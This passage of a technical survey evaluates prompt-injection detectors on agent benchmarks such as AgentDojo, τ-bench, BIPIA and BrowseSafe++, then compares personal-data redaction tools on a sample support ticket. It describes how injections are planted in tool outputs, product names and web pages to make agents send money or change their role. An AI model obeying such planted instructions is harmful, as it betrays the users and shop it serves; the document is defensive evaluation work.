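The detector only returns a verdict, and the application must decide how to respond. Applications usually refuse a flagged user message, but they have more options for a flagged tool output.

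The simplest response to a suspected injection is to drop the tool's output. *RAISED* (2026) describes a setup in which the application replaces the entire tool response with a notice that it has omitted data because of a suspected injection, and the agent carries on. If a shop's email search returns five messages and one looks suspicious, the agent loses all five, including any legitimate customer email. Checking each email separately would let the application remove only the suspicious one.

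A finer method removes only the suspicious sentences. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) looks for sentences that don't fit the user's instruction, then uses their links to neighbouring sentences to find the rest of the injected passage. This keeps more of the useful text, but mistakes are harder to notice because the assistant may still answer confidently after the filter deletes a line of a customer's email.

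Stopping the task and asking a person is safer when the next step would send data or change an order, but it takes staff time. Because most of the shop's alarms would be false, reviewers might soon start approving everything. The shop could ask for human review only when flagged text comes before such a step, and drop the text in all other cases.

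## How many injections do detectors catch, and how much harmless text do they block?

PIGuard catches 95.1% of the injections in one public test set and 2.1% in another when its threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless texts. Liu measured both rates in an October 2026 test of fifteen open detectors and found that a benchmark score mostly doesn't predict how a detector behaves inside an agent.

Teams choose detectors by such scores. In November 2025, Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* compared nine open guardrails. According to Liu, it concluded from BIPIA's email and table tasks that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively. WashU's news item *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* then reported that PIGuard had ranked first among all the models tested. The shop's assistant reads search results and order records, so a team there needs to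 know whether a top score on BIPIA carries over to those inputs.

### Replaying the correct tool calls

Liu counted false alarms on 339 harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, which comes with the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task. Liu ran those calls with no attack and no language model, and recorded what the tools returned. The outputs contained no injections, so every flag was a false alarm.

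Liu then put one of AgentDojo's standard attacks into every slot that an attacker could control and ran the same calls again. Outputs that differed from those of the clean run counted as injected, and the rest counted as harmless. Across three attack wordings, this produced 432 injected and 585 harmless outputs.

Liu first tried to label the outputs by searching each one for the planted text. AgentDojo breaks long lines when it formats an output, so the search never found one of the three attacks and labelled every output containing it as harmless. Correct detections of that attack would have counted as false alarms.

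The second test set uses τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, so it is the closest to the shop. Replaying its 675 tasks gave 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench has no attacks, so Liu appended InjecAgent's instructions to product names, which a marketplace seller could plausibly write, and got 584 injected outputs. The third set is BIPIA, with 1,200 harmless and 2,435 injected emails, tables and code answers.

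The fifteen detectors range from encoders released in 2023 to models built in 2026 to check agents' inputs. Liu also tested the two chat-model judges described earlier.

### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

The table shows the share of injections that seven of the detectors and both judges caught, each at the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless texts in that test set.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
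|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how often two test sets put a pair of detectors in the same order. A value of 1 means they order every pair the same way, 0 means they do so for about half the pairs, and −1 means they do so for none. The correlation between BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, so knowing which of two detectors does better on BIPIA doesn't help predict which does better on AgentDojo. The correlation between the two agent benchmarks is 0.28, so they order roughly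 64% of pairs the same way, but with only fifteen detectors even that could be due to chance.

Some of the individual figures are uncertain. One per cent of 585 harmless outputs is about six, so a few unusual texts determine the threshold. The Llama judge's 95% interval on AgentDojo runs from 27% to 75%. The difference between PIGuard's results on AgentDojo and BIPIA is reliable, since its intervals are 0% to 4.4% and 93.1% to 96.1% respectively.

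PIGuard's performance collapses on AgentDojo because it scores many harmless outputs as high as attacks. At its default threshold of 0.5, it catches 73.1% of the injected outputs and flags 20.0% of the harmless ones. Raising the threshold enough to let those harmless outputs through also lets nearly all of the attacks through.

Detection rates also depend on the attacker's goal. In AgentDojo, every injection is an instruction to take an action, such as sending money. BIPIA also includes instructions to do an unrelated, harmless task. PIGuard caught 93% of these, and no other approach caught more than 39%. Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that change how the assistant answers the user's question, but only 16% of one group of code attacks. A high score on AgentDojo therefore gives the shop little reason to expect a detector to catch a planted instruction to add an advert to every reply.

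These attacks are all fixed texts from public benchmarks. An attacker who can revise an attack would lower every detection rate in the table, so Liu treats the rates as upper bounds. The false-alarm rates don't depend on the attacker.

### What the detectors had trained on

Only two of the fifteen detectors come with enough public information to audit their training data. Liu searched PIGuard's training set for the opening characters of BIPIA's attacks and clean texts, and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They included 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training, and 31% of its clean emails. None of the attacks from the test half appeared.

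Liu's main results use only the test attacks, which PIGuard's developers hadn't trained on. Adding the training attacks back raises PIGuard's score slightly, from 95.1% to 97.9%. But both sets of attacks come from the same source, and BIPIA inserts them into the same kinds of email and table. PIGuard had learned what BIPIA items look like, and an email to the shop looks different. The search finds only exact copies, so the real overlap may be larger.

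Horizon-Labs, by contrast, leads on both agent benchmarks, even though Liu checked five public collections in its training data and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. It had been trained on the same format, with instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs in the same format as their training inputs. The earlier PIGuard result is consistent with this, since PIGuard gained nothing from having seen InjecAgent's instructions as short prompts.

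This is a good explanation for PIGuard, but not for every result in the table. Sheltron was also trained on agents' inputs, yet it caught only 20.1% of injections on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, though its documentation mentions no such training. The wording of the attacks probably explains part of the difference. AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly and tell it to ignore its instructions, which is what Prompt Guard 2 is designed to detect. Liu gives the same explanation for Prismor, which was trained on two sets of ordinary prompts and caught 72.2% on AgentDojo but only 15.2% on τ-bench.

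For Wolf Defender the question is open. Its documentation reports an evaluation on AgentDojo's attacks, and its training data isn't public.

### From flagged outputs to blocked tasks

Because one flag can cost the customer the whole task, false alarms add up over a task's outputs as they do over a document's windows. ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of AgentDojo's clean outputs at its default threshold, and a task has about 3.5 outputs. If the errors were independent, the share of tasks with at least one false alarm would be:

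1 − (1 − 0.301)^3.5 ≈ 71%

Liu measured 69.1%. The table makes the same comparison for other detectors, all at their default thresholds.

| Detector | AgentDojo outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, predicted | Tasks blocked, measured | τ-bench outputs flagged | τ-bench tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
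| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

Where the measured figure is well below the prediction, the false alarms cluster within the same tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks far fewer tasks, presumably because certain tools trigger it repeatedly within the same task. A team has to count the blocked tasks directly because it can't work out their number from the false-positive rate alone.

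ProtectAI v2 would interrupt four out of five of τ-bench's customer-service tasks even when there is no attack. Tests on ordinary prose would not reveal this problem, because the same detector flags only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails. Another detector, Qualifire Sentinel, shows the opposite pattern, flagging 18.2% of ordinary text but under 1% of tool outputs on either benchmark.

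Detectors that raise more false alarms on one agent benchmark also tend to raise more on the other (rank correlation 0.67). A team can therefore use public results on tool outputs to rule out detectors that block too much harmless text, but those results poorly predict which detector catches the most attacks.

Changing the input format helps a little. When Liu gave PIGuard only the values from AgentDojo's outputs, without the field names, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% and it still caught about as many attacks. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 3.0% of attacks.

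The shop can repeat the harmless half of this experiment in a few days. It writes down the correct tool calls for a few hundred typical questions, runs them on a copy of the system, passes the outputs through each candidate detector and counts the tasks in which that detector flags something. This test needs no attacks or language model, and it would have shown ProtectAI v2's high rate of false alarms.

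### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a developer's own test overstates a detector's performance. Fomin collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless texts, about 105,000 items, and trained simple classifiers on a language model's activations. Testers usually train a classifier on part of every dataset and score it on the rest. Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn, trained the classifier on the others, and scored it on the one held out.

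With Llama-3.1-8B, the area under the curve fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 percentage points. Some individual differences were larger than this average. A classifier trained on some of the Enron company's business emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of other Enron emails, but it flagged 17.4% when Fomin left Enron out of the training data. A shop that buys a detector is in the same situation as the second test, because the seller has never seen the shop's emails.

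Part of the problem may be that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset a text came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with under 6% for guessing. Five of the datasets contain only harmless texts and six contain only attacks, so a classifier that recognises one of these datasets can label its texts correctly without detecting attacks. Fomin does not claim that this is the cause. The best of seven standard remedies improved accuracy by only 0.7 points.

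Fomin also ran three ready-made guards on the same data. The conference abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that all three fail on indirect attacks aimed at agents, detecting 7% to 37%:

| Guard | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged | Fomin's classifier at the same false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 60.4% |
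| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 7.1% | 4.4% | 64.9% |

These injections are in emails, tables and code. Fomin scored InjecAgent's tool outputs separately because the judge caught 21.5% of them, while the other two guards couldn't read the tool descriptions. Llama Guard's weak result is unsurprising because it is built to spot harmful content. Fomin claims in the full paper's summary that the paper's classifiers beat all three guards on indirect attacks at equal false-positive rates, but in the last column Prompt Guard 2 caught nearly twice as many as they did.

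The judge's low score depends heavily on the question. Fomin tried four wordings on a smaller sample:

| Wording of the judge's instructions | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Casts the model as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The last wording flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, which makes it unusable even though it otherwise looks excellent. Among the usable versions, worked examples helped most, and they might have helped Liu's judges too.

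### Long documents

Most public test sets use short texts, but a customer's email thread can run to thousands of words. *LongPIBench* covers four tasks with long inputs: reviewing a research paper, screening a CV, reviewing code and summarising an email thread. Each task has 100 synthetic documents and a set of real ones, ranging from a few thousand to tens of thousands of tokens. In the detector tests, the injection is disguised as a message from someone in authority, such as an IT administrator.

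The table gives the range over the four synthetic sets for six of the nine detectors.

| Detector | Harmless documents flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 41% to 95% | 0% to 5% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0% to 4% | 37% to 98% |
| DataSentinel | 54% to 100% | 0% to 14% |
| Attention Tracker | 23% to 43% | 0% to 21% |
| PIShield | 0% | 13% to 85% |
| ProtectAI's encoder | 0% | 100% |

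None of the detectors is fit for the shop's mailbox. PIShield, which uses a model's internal features, comes closest to being useful because it raised no false alarms on 400 documents and caught 87% of the attacks on code review. On email threads, it caught only 15%. Attention Tracker caught 79% of the attacks on email threads, but it also flagged 43% of the harmless threads. Results on the real documents were similar.

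ProtectAI's encoder takes at most 512 tokens, so it may have missed every attack because it didn't process most of each document. *LongPIBench* doesn't establish whether this happened.

With 100 documents per set, the margin of error is up to about ten percentage points either way, so only the large differences in the table are meaningful. The detector tests also use only one style of attack.

### Web pages

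*BrowseSafe++* is the only one of these test sets built mainly from injections found on live websites. It has 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair differ only by an injection in one of them, so a detector can't score well by learning that attacks tend to appear on certain kinds of page. Of the injections, 32,187 come from pages that a browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

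The test portion has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages. The benchmark's tables give accuracy and false-positive rate, from which recall follows:

recall = 2 × accuracy − (1 − FPR)

These are the results for selected models reading the pages as HTML, the code behind a web page:

| Model | Recall | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained on this benchmark) | 98.0% | 1.4% |
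| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9% | 1.4% |

Even very capable general models flag too many clean pages when a prompt asks them to look for injections. If the errors were independent, GPT-6 Astra would raise at least one false alarm about 79% of the time when an agent read ten clean pages for a task. The prompt may be part of the cause here too. The benchmark's developers checked the finished pages with Claude Sonnet 5 and kept a pair only if the model judged the clean page harmless in every format. With the detection prompt, the same model flagged a quarter of the clean HTML pages.

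BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector with 0.8 billion parameters, does far better and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the frontier models. But its training and test pages come from the same benchmark, as was true of PIGuard on BIPIA. The paired design removes one shortcut, and the detector has not seen the test pages before. It is still unknown how well it would do on another site's pages or on the shop's order records.

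The way the developers chose the injections also inflates recall. A page entered the collection only if a classifier or pattern rule flagged it and three large models then found an injection in at least four of six votes. The test therefore leaves out attacks that these filters missed. GPT-5.5 was one of the three voters, so its 97.6% recall is especially inflated.

The format of the page changes the results even when the injection survives intact. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate rises from 1.4% on HTML to 7.4% on Markdown, a plainer text format. Models' miss rates were also higher on Markdown, by 14 to 16 percentage points for fake preferences, fake tools and changes of role, but by only 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. A team should therefore test its detector on the format its agent reads.

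A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Fifteen of the models also carried out the user's task on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection when asked to look for one. This supports using a separate detection step even when the agent's own model is strong. However, the original injections, used as written, succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks against seven agents, so most of those that slip past a detector would do no harm.

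### Why studies disagree about the same detector

ProtectAI v2 appears in several studies, with results that look impossible to reconcile:

| Study | Text | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rai | Synthetic retrieved passages | 88.8% | 7.0% |
| Liu, default threshold | AgentDojo tool outputs | 58.6% | 20.0% |
| Liu, 1% threshold | AgentDojo tool outputs | 0.5% | 1.0% |
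| Liu, default threshold | BIPIA | 9.0% | 12.6% |
| Fomin | Emails, tables, code, tool outputs | 8.0% | 4.2% |

The second and third rows use the same outputs, and changing only the threshold takes the detector from catching most attacks to catching almost none. The last two rows come from different researchers but use largely the same BIPIA attacks, and their recall is nearly the same. Rai's attacks are easier for this detector. Many tell the assistant to ignore its instructions or take on a new role, and they appear in ordinary prose without the field names that set off false alarms.

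The same goes for a sixth result, from *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025), which found that LLM Guard, an open toolkit, caught every attack sample but had the most false alarms of the three tools compared. In the tests for *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, LLM Guard's injection scanner used the ProtectAI v2 classifier. If the earlier study used the same classifier, its perfect recall and the 0.5% above could both be correct.

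The choice of threshold and harmless text can explain most of the spread in results for the first Prompt Guard. It caught 9.4% of attacks when Jacob and colleagues limited false positives to 0.1%, and 90.0% in Rai's test, where it also flagged 69.0% of harmless passages.

Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of the indirect injections in Fomin's study, compared with 10.4% on BIPIA and 69.4% on AgentDojo in Liu's. The mix of attacks may explain why Fomin's figure falls between Liu's two. About 59% of Fomin's indirect injections come from BIPIA and the rest from LLMail, a contest in which people attacked an email assistant. If Prompt Guard 2 caught a tenth of the BIPIA attacks in both studies, it must have caught about three quarters of the LLMail attacks. That would be good news for the shop, since its attackers would also be writing emails.

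The false alarms on long documents are harder to explain. *LongPIBench* reports that Prompt Guard 2 flagged every one of its real, harmless email threads, which come from the Enron archive. The other two studies also used Enron emails, but their false-positive rates on all harmless text were 0.1% (Liu) and 0.4% (Fomin). Length can't explain a gap that wide. A 10,000-token thread has about 20 windows, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window would flag only about 2% of threads. To flag 95% of threads, the rate per window would have to be about 14%. A very low threshold would produce this pattern of few misses and many false alarms, but the detection section of *LongPIBench* gives no threshold. Until someone reruns the test with the settings stated, the shop should not rely on either the high or the low rates for its own long threads, and should measure the rate itself.

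### Commercial detectors

Nearly all of this evidence concerns open detectors. Liu left out commercial detection services because they are closed. Outsiders can't audit what such a service trained on, so a vendor's score on a public benchmark could have the same training-data problem as PIGuard's score on BIPIA.

*BrowseSafe++* provides rare data on a detector in live use. The browser agent's own classifier flagged about 603,000 pages in a little over a year. Adding a sample of pages that matched pattern rules and removing duplicates gave 1.09 million candidates, and the three large models confirmed an injection on 58,036 of them. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right. The classifier may have been set to flag pages on weak evidence, and the voting models also make mistakes. Still, the figure is close to the 7% precision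 of the shop's imaginary detector.

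## How is personal data detected, and what is missed?

Some personal data is easier to detect than an injection, because card numbers and email addresses have a fixed form. Names, home addresses and remarks about someone's health don't. Suppose the shop receives this support ticket:

> hi, olivia here. order 7302994511802264 never came. I paid with card 4111 1111 1111 1111. Please ring my husband, Daniel Okafor, on 0151 496 0123, he's at home after his chemo. Or write to me at olivia dot marsh at example dot com

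It contains six pieces of personal data: two names, a card number, a phone number, an email address and a health detail about someone who isn't the customer. The assistant needs the order number to find the parcel, so filtering out that number is a mistake.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest personal-data detectors, like the simplest injection detectors, use regular expressions. A pattern for email addresses matches some characters, an @ sign and a domain, so it misses Olivia's address. A pattern for sixteen-digit numbers matches the card number but also the order number.

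A checksum can distinguish Olivia's card number from her order number. The Luhn check, used for card numbers, doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid card number is divisible by 10. Olivia's card gives 30 and her order number gives 64, so the check rejects only the order number. About one in ten random numbers passes by chance. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) uses a similar check for US bank routing numbers, with the same rate of chance passes.

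Checksums can also make a detector miss a real disclosure. If Olivia mistypes one digit of her card number, the check fails, but anyone who reads the ticket can still see the other fifteen digits. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) therefore describes a detector that flags whatever the text presents as a card number, including "ends in 4327", and leaves checksums to a later step. It doesn't count a number as a card number when the text calls it an order number, even if the number passes the Luhn check.

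### Names, and how Presidio combines methods

No pattern matches every name. Named-entity recognition (NER) instead uses a model trained on labelled sentences to mark each word as the beginning of a name, the inside of one, or neither. It would probably mark "Daniel Okafor" as a person, but it might miss "olivia" because NER models rely partly on capital letters. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives examples in which a common tool finds the name in "hey Olivia" but misses it in "hey olivia".

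Presidio, an open-source framework from Microsoft, is the usual baseline in tests. It uses patterns and checksums for structured data, and a named-entity recognition (NER) model from the spaCy library for people and places. Nearby words such as "card" can raise a finding's score, and the team sets the threshold. Presidio usually needs some adjustment. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had to add patterns for US street addresses, postcodes and birth dates. They also needed a list of words to ignore, because the NER model took the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person.

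### Models built for personal data

GLiNER models take a list of labels along with the text and mark the passages that fit each label. The shop could add "health condition" to the list without retraining the model, which might then flag the mention of chemo. But Hsu and Berlin point out that longer lists of labels make every check slower. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) presents a recent version with 0.3 billion parameters that covers 42 types of personal data.

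OpenAI's Privacy Filter, also released in 2026, has eight fixed categories. Each token can get one of 33 labels: one for ordinary text and four for each category (beginning, inside, end, or single-token item). A decoding step then picks the best valid sequence of labels, so that an "end" never appears without a "beginning". None of the eight categories covers health, so the filter would leave the mention of chemo in the ticket even if it worked perfectly.

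These models depend heavily on clues in the text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall recall of 0.863 when a phrase such as "my home landline number" comes before the data, 0.705 when it comes after, and 0.584 when there is no clue. For phone numbers, recall falls from 0.919 to 0.318. Olivia's spelled-out email address is less of a problem, since the filter caught 97.6% of the addresses written that way.

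A general chat model can also detect personal data. The prompt lists the types to look for, the model copies out each item it finds word for word, and a program then searches the ticket for those words. The model could recognise both the mention of chemo and the lower-case name. However, it is slower, and if another company runs it, the shop has to send that company the data it wants to protect.

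### The most sensitive data

In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches on synthetic text in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. They ran five detectors on 1,000 records. The table shows F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R). It also shows recall on the most sensitive tier of data, which includes religion, health, criminal offences and birth dates.

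| Detector | F1, all data | Recall, most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio also had a recall of only 0.02 on partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, compared with 0.78 for GPT-4.1 and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its recall on obfuscated mentions was 0.07, but this matters less than it seems because that class includes text that was already masked, such as "[NAME]", and missing it exposes no personal data.

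The ranking of the detectors is believable, but Presidio's 0.07 is a poor forecast for the shop. Presidio found almost nothing in many of the 51 categories, which suggests that it lacked suitable recognisers, and a team can add some of those. Even for fully written-out data, its recall was only 0.23. The language models' scores may also be too high, since Vats and colleagues warn that religion and health stand out more clearly in generated text than they might in real text. Privacy Filter's 0.57 comes largely from its broad account-number label, and it still performs poorly on categories such as religion.

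### Why one tool gets such different results

Zhou and colleagues tested Presidio on 1,000 maths tutoring sessions. Its recall was 0.747 but its precision was 0.254, so about three out of four flags were wrong. Most of the errors came from Presidio wrongly marking 3,386 pieces of text as dates, because fractions and sums look like dates. The sessions contained only three real dates. Without the date recogniser, Presidio's precision would have been about 0.60, judging by the error counts for each category. The shop's order and tracking numbers could cause similar false alarms, so it should check false alarms by category before replacing the whole detector.

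Language models did much better. Gemini 3 Pro, with a prompt identifying which messages were mostly maths, reached a precision of 0.888 and a recall of 0.764, with 16 false dates. All the recall figures are probably too high, because Zhou and colleagues didn't have the original transcripts. They used a language model to correct the tutoring platform's own Presidio redactions, so names that both Presidio and the model missed aren't in the answer key.

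In the test by Yashwant and colleagues, by contrast, Presidio caught everything. They compared four designs on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 pieces of personal data:

| Design | Personal data caught | Median time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns only | 88.9% | 0.20 ms | 0.49 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 37.59 ms | 49.96 ms |
| Presidio for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 30.23 ms | 43.42 ms |
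| spaCy's NER for names, patterns for the rest | 100% | 13.48 ms | 17.10 ms |

All four designs also kept all 600 skills, employers and other terms that the application needed. Detection takes little time compared with the language model call that follows, which took a median of 9,120 ms. Even Presidio adds only 0.41% to that, so speed is little reason to choose patterns alone.

The 100% result is much weaker evidence. All four designs share a rule that removes the name of the person whose name the system already has, so the NER model was needed only to find one reference's name in each résumé. Those 100 references share just five names. Yashwant and colleagues say the result doesn't carry over to messier text. The shared rule is still a good idea because it ignores capitalization. If Olivia is logged in, it catches "olivia", which NER might miss.

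Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared several detectors on 32 datasets. On English customer-support messages, Privacy Filter had the best F1 (0.596), ahead of Presidio (0.430), GPT-4o (0.420) and GLiNER (0.349). It found 84% of the personal data, but more than half of its flags were wrong. Its scores were high for email addresses (0.975) and phone numbers (0.920) but low for names (0.394) and postal addresses (0.304). Uppala required exact boundaries, so an address flagged without its house number counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

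An ordinary encoder fine-tuned on only 100 labelled examples beat Privacy Filter on French, German and Spanish support text. Some of its lead is because Uppala scored the encoder more leniently. Still, labelling 100 tickets takes perhaps a day, and the shop needs labelled tickets for testing anyway.

Uppala reports an F1 of about 0.04 for Arabic script and 0.03 for Cyrillic, while the model card gives 0.88 for Arabic and 0.90 for Russian, but the tests measure different things. Uppala's texts are encyclopaedic and the answer key includes every person's name, whereas OpenAI trained the filter to flag private people. Even in English, the filter scored only 0.397 on Uppala's test.

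### What counts as personal data

A detector's score also depends on how the test defines each category of personal data. Hsu and Berlin used a language model to relabel two public benchmarks, with one written definition for each of twelve categories. They then trained a small encoder on other datasets relabelled in the same way. On one benchmark, the same encoder output found 90.9% of driving licence numbers by the new labels and 30.6% by the original ones. The original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but the new ones don't, because the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

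Two other language models judged a sample of these disputed labels and agreed with Hsu and Berlin in about 70% of cases. So the new labels are probably better, but they discard some real personal data.

Hsu and Berlin set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged a given category in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. These are the recalls on the same benchmark, by the new labels:

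| Detector | Card numbers | Phone numbers | Email addresses | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Berlin's encoder | 97.6% | 90.4% | 99.9% | 20 ms |
| NVIDIA's GLiNER | 68.5% | 80.8% | 98.3% | 77 ms |
| GLiNER2-PII | 56.8% | 93.5% | 98.2% | 27 ms |
| Privacy Filter | Not compared | 94.8% | 99.0% | 174 ms |

The GLiNER models often detected a card number but labelled it as the wrong type. One labelled a German customer's card number as a phone number. If the shop blocks card numbers but only logs phone numbers, that card number would get through.

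Developers also tend to do best on tests they built themselves. *Meddies-PII* (2026), a medical example, reports an F1 of 0.878 for its own detector on its own benchmark, against 0.540 for the runner-up, Privacy Filter. The detector also came first on the outside benchmarks in the comparison, so its lead doesn't come only from being tested on its own benchmark, but a gap that size is unlikely to hold on the shop's tickets.

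### From identifiers to documents

Recall per identifier makes leaks look rarer than they are, because a document usually contains several identifiers. If a detector finds each identifier with probability r and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of n is 1 − rⁿ. With 95% recall and ten identifiers, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

| Recall per identifier | 6 identifiers (Olivia's ticket) | 10 identifiers | 24 identifiers (an average REDACT record) |
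|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
| 95% | 26% | 40% | 71% |
| 99% | 6% | 10% | 21% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

Misses are rarely independent, so the share of documents that leak can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. The patterns-only design caught 88.9% of the personal data in the résumés, which had nine items each. The formula predicts that 65% of the résumés would leak something, but all of them did, because each contained the name of one reference and the patterns missed every such name. If the misses had been concentrated in a few résumés, most of the others would have leaked nothing. A team should therefore count leaking documents directly, and count leaked card numbers separately from leaked postcodes.

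### Masks, placeholders and surrogates

After detection, the application can mask the data with asterisks or replace it with either a placeholder such as [PERSON_1] or a surrogate, which is an invented value of the same type. Microsoft also describes hashing and encryption for use with Presidio.

Plain masking loses the most information. If both names in Olivia's ticket become asterisks, the model can't tell who wants the parcel and who will answer the phone. Numbered placeholders distinguish people, though not always correctly. In Yashwant and colleagues' scheme, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and "Andre" alone becomes [PERSON_2], so one man gets two placeholders. Surrogates can have the same flaw. In an example from *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), "Marie Curie" becomes "Ágnes Orosz" but "Marie" becomes "Taru".

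Jathanna compared surrogates with placeholders using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. Surrogates scored 94.85% and placeholders 81.59%. A sentence with an invented name will naturally resemble the original more closely than one with a bracketed label, so the higher score doesn't show that customers would get better answers. Jathanna also asked a language model to recover the original values from 100 messages. It recovered none from the surrogates and 1.53% from the placeholders.

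Surrogates can hide a failure because they look real. If the software fails to restore the original values before a tool call, an order lookup searches for a person who doesn't exist or finds the wrong one. A bracketed label would produce an obvious error.

The simplest way to keep an application useful is to leave in the personal data that the task requires, but this is difficult to automate. Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *PII-Bench* that models detect personal data adequately but are much worse at judging which of it the user's question needs. In Olivia's case, the assistant needs the order number and perhaps the phone number, but not the card number or the mention of chemotherapy.

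### Prompts, retrieved text and responses

Scanning prompts protects the customer's personal data from the application's own suppliers. If the shop redacts the ticket before the model call, the model provider, the logs and the debugging records all receive the redacted version. The shop has to redact the conversation history too, because a system that cleans only the latest message resends the earlier ones unredacted with every turn. For this reason, Jathanna keeps two histories, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the model.

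The shop can remove personal data from retrieved text earlier, when it adds documents to its search index. De Bourcy and colleagues list this among Privacy Filter's intended uses. It works well for old tickets and help pages, since no question can retrieve a phone number that isn't in the index. It doesn't work for order records, because the shop needs the addresses in them.

A scan of the response covers data from every source, including anything the model memorised in training. But it comes too late to stop the provider from receiving the data, and a false alarm can remove a phone number the customer asked the assistant to confirm. The reasoning that models write out before they answer may also need a scan. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) examines leaks in this reasoning and compares four kinds of detector: rules, a simple word-based classifier, GLiNER and a language model as judge.

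### Accidents and attacks

Olivia volunteered her data, and nobody was trying to steal it. An attacker would ask the assistant for another customer's details, or plant a request for them in an email. The detector benchmarks test cases like Olivia's. REDACT, MathEd-PII (the tutoring benchmark by Zhou and colleagues) and the tests by Hsu and Berlin all give a detector a fixed text and count what it finds. The Privacy Filter model card and *Meddies-PII* include "adversarial" examples, but these are awkwardly written data, and nobody adapts them to the filter's behaviour.

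High recall on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a detector would stop an attacker from extracting personal data. An attacker can try many times and can influence the form the data takes. The results on partial mentions give some indication of how detectors handle unusual forms, but nobody chose those mentions to evade detectors.

Other benchmarks test what an assistant reveals. *MuPPET* (2026) covers conversations with several participants and cites similar work on agents, such as PrivacyLens and AgentLeak. Jannawar also tested whether planted strings could be extracted through a working application. That test measured how easily the application leaked the strings, but didn't isolate which leaks a PII detector would have stopped.

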